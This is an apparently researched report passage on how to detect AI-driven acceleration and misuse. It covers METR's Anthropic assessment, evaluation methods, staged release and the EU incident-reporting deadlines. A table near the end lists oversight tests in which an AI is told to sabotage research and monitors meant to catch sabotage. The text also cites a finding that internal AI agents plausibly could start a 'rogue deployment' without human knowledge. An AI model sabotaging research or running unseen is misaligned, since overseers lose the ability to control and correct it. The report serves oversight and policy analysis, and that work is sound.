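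Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but Anthropic offered one of its team members a job before or during the work. That person declined, and a colleague reviewed their contribution because of the offer. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models was restricted.

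Even so, the assessment is better evidence about Anthropic's speed than any coding score. It also found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". If both this finding and the headline figure are right, most of the gain so far has come from people and AI working together, a kind of change that a test of full automation would not detect.

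### Measuring AI use in other organizations

Most organizations that use AI have no group like METR to study them, and what they produce is harder to score than a model. They first have to decide what to measure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding this before testing starts.

Holmes and colleagues give the example of a publicly owned railway with 1,000 employees that wants AI to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. A typical evaluation would compare the ranking with some measure of who was best qualified. Holmes and colleagues instead begin with interviews, documents and a map of how hiring works. Staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether they are losing skills, and who gets the blame for a bad choice. The evaluators turn each concern into something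 they can observe, and record whether testing the software is enough or they need to watch people use it.

They also write down how the tool could affect the result. For instance, a busy recruiter may read only the applications at the top of the list, so a small error in the ranking could decide who gets an interview. If the railway later hires worse controllers, this record helps it work out whether the cause was the model, the workload or the way it rewards recruiters. Holmes and colleagues illustrate the procedure but don't test whether it leads to better decisions. The procedure also depends on people saying what matters to them, which people at a railway are much more likely to do than members of a ransomware group.

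The US standards institute NIST took a related approach in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which it launched in 2024. ARIA has three levels. Evaluators test the model's abilities, red teams try to make it break its rules, and ordinary people then use it in field tests. The field tests can find problems that depend on how people respond to the model. But the pilot had people try simple applications, such as a meal planner, so it didn't show how a company might reorganize around AI.

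AI companies can learn more from the records of people who use their models. In 2024, Anthropic described a system for doing this called Clio. An AI model summarizes each conversation without personal details, groups similar summaries and describes each group. Analysts see the descriptions rather than the conversations, and the system leaves out groups too small to protect people's privacy. Analysts would see if some new kind of work suddenly grew, perhaps before anyone outside the company noticed.

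The rule that protects privacy may also hide the users who matter most. A five-person gang with an original way of working could be too small to form a group. Companies can investigate single accounts for misuse, as Anthropic did in the cases described earlier, but they need a reason to look. Usage records also cover only an organization's use of AI. They might show that a company was making ten times as many coding requests as before, but not that it had dismissed half of its reviewers.

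AI developers can limit the damage from unknown risks by releasing a model in stages, first to a small group and later to everyone. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. If a developer chose some of the early users at random, it could compare changes in their work with changes in the work of those still waiting. But a first stage without serious incidents is weak evidence that rare harms won't occur later. If 300 organizations use a model for three months and none has a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the usual 95% limit is 3/300). At that rate, there could be 1,000 incidents if 100,000 organizations then used the model for three months. Three months may also be too short to see how work changes. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, programmers needed about nine months of AI use to double their output.

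Once a model is in general use, incident reports become more important. Most list what went wrong but omit how people had organized the work. Chan and colleagues recommend recording the task, the model, how independently it was working and how someone noticed the problem. It would also help to record how many agents took part and who could have stopped them. With those details, investigators could see whether seemingly unrelated incidents came from the same way of organizing work.

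### What the EU's code requires after release

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns some of these ideas into commitments. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. After releasing such a model, signatories must keep gathering information about its risks, for example from users and incident databases, and give independent evaluators adequate free access to it. They must also update their safety report on their most capable models at least every six months.

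They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the deadline depends on the harm. It runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
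| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines are short, but the company has to learn about the incident first. A hospital hit by ransomware usually can't tell which AI model the attackers used, if any. The six-monthly updates are slow by comparison. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year.

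### Which signals could come early enough

A warning is useful only if people can measure the change, decide what to do and do it before the harm occurs. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July, almost four months earlier. Nothing disastrous had happened, and METR thinks the risk was low, but a faster-moving danger could have caused harm before the warning was published. Chan and colleagues accept that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened. One remaining human task could also hold back a laboratory that has automated almost everything else. Automating that task might speed up research dramatically but would barely change the metrics.

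The earliest signals are probably decisions a company has to make before its AI can do something new. The comparison of the main signals in the table is a judgement.

| Signal | When it appears | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets permission to act without approval | Before it acts | The company |
| The company plans more computing for its own agents | Often before the work begins | The company |
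| Oversight fails in a test with an AI told to sabotage research | Before real sabotage, if the company tests early | The company and invited testers |
| Reviewers catch real attempts at sabotage | Before a successful attempt, if they catch most of them | The company |
| Researchers' time and AI's part in decisions shift | While the organization is changing | The company |
| Headcount or capital share changes | Usually afterwards | The company, with rough estimates by outsiders |
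| A serious incident occurs | After the harm | The company, the victim or a regulator |

Permissions and oversight tests seem the most promising, because a company could agree in advance to link them. For instance, it could let AI agents start large training runs without approval only if its monitors had caught at least 95% of sabotage attempts in a recent test. The company would not need to estimate how fast its research was advancing before it acted.

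In nearly every row, the company holds the data and has commercial reasons to keep them secret. It may also have a reason to understate automation if it fears regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company far ahead of the others. Independent access is possible when companies agree to it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined non-public information, including internal AI use, from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge.

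Criminal groups won't answer surveys, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers, like the operators of Mali's surveillance platform, leaves no usage records with the model's developer. Investigators have to rely on traces that these groups can't avoid leaving, such as payments to initial access brokers. Unusually large payments to these brokers have tended to be followed by a rise in ransom payments over the next 30 days. That is enough time to warn likely victims and fix known weaknesses, but not to rebuild a hospital's network.

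A lone operator whose agents break into networks themselves does not need a broker and would not appear in those payments. Defenders could still detect some of these operators with decoy networks, which have no legitimate users and record everything an intruder does. Defenders would not need anyone's permission to watch intruders this way. If intruders began to attack many decoys at once and move through them without the pauses a person needs, that would be evidence of a new way of working, whichever model was behind it. However, defenders would see only the groups that fell for the decoys, and they could not be sure that AI was responsible.
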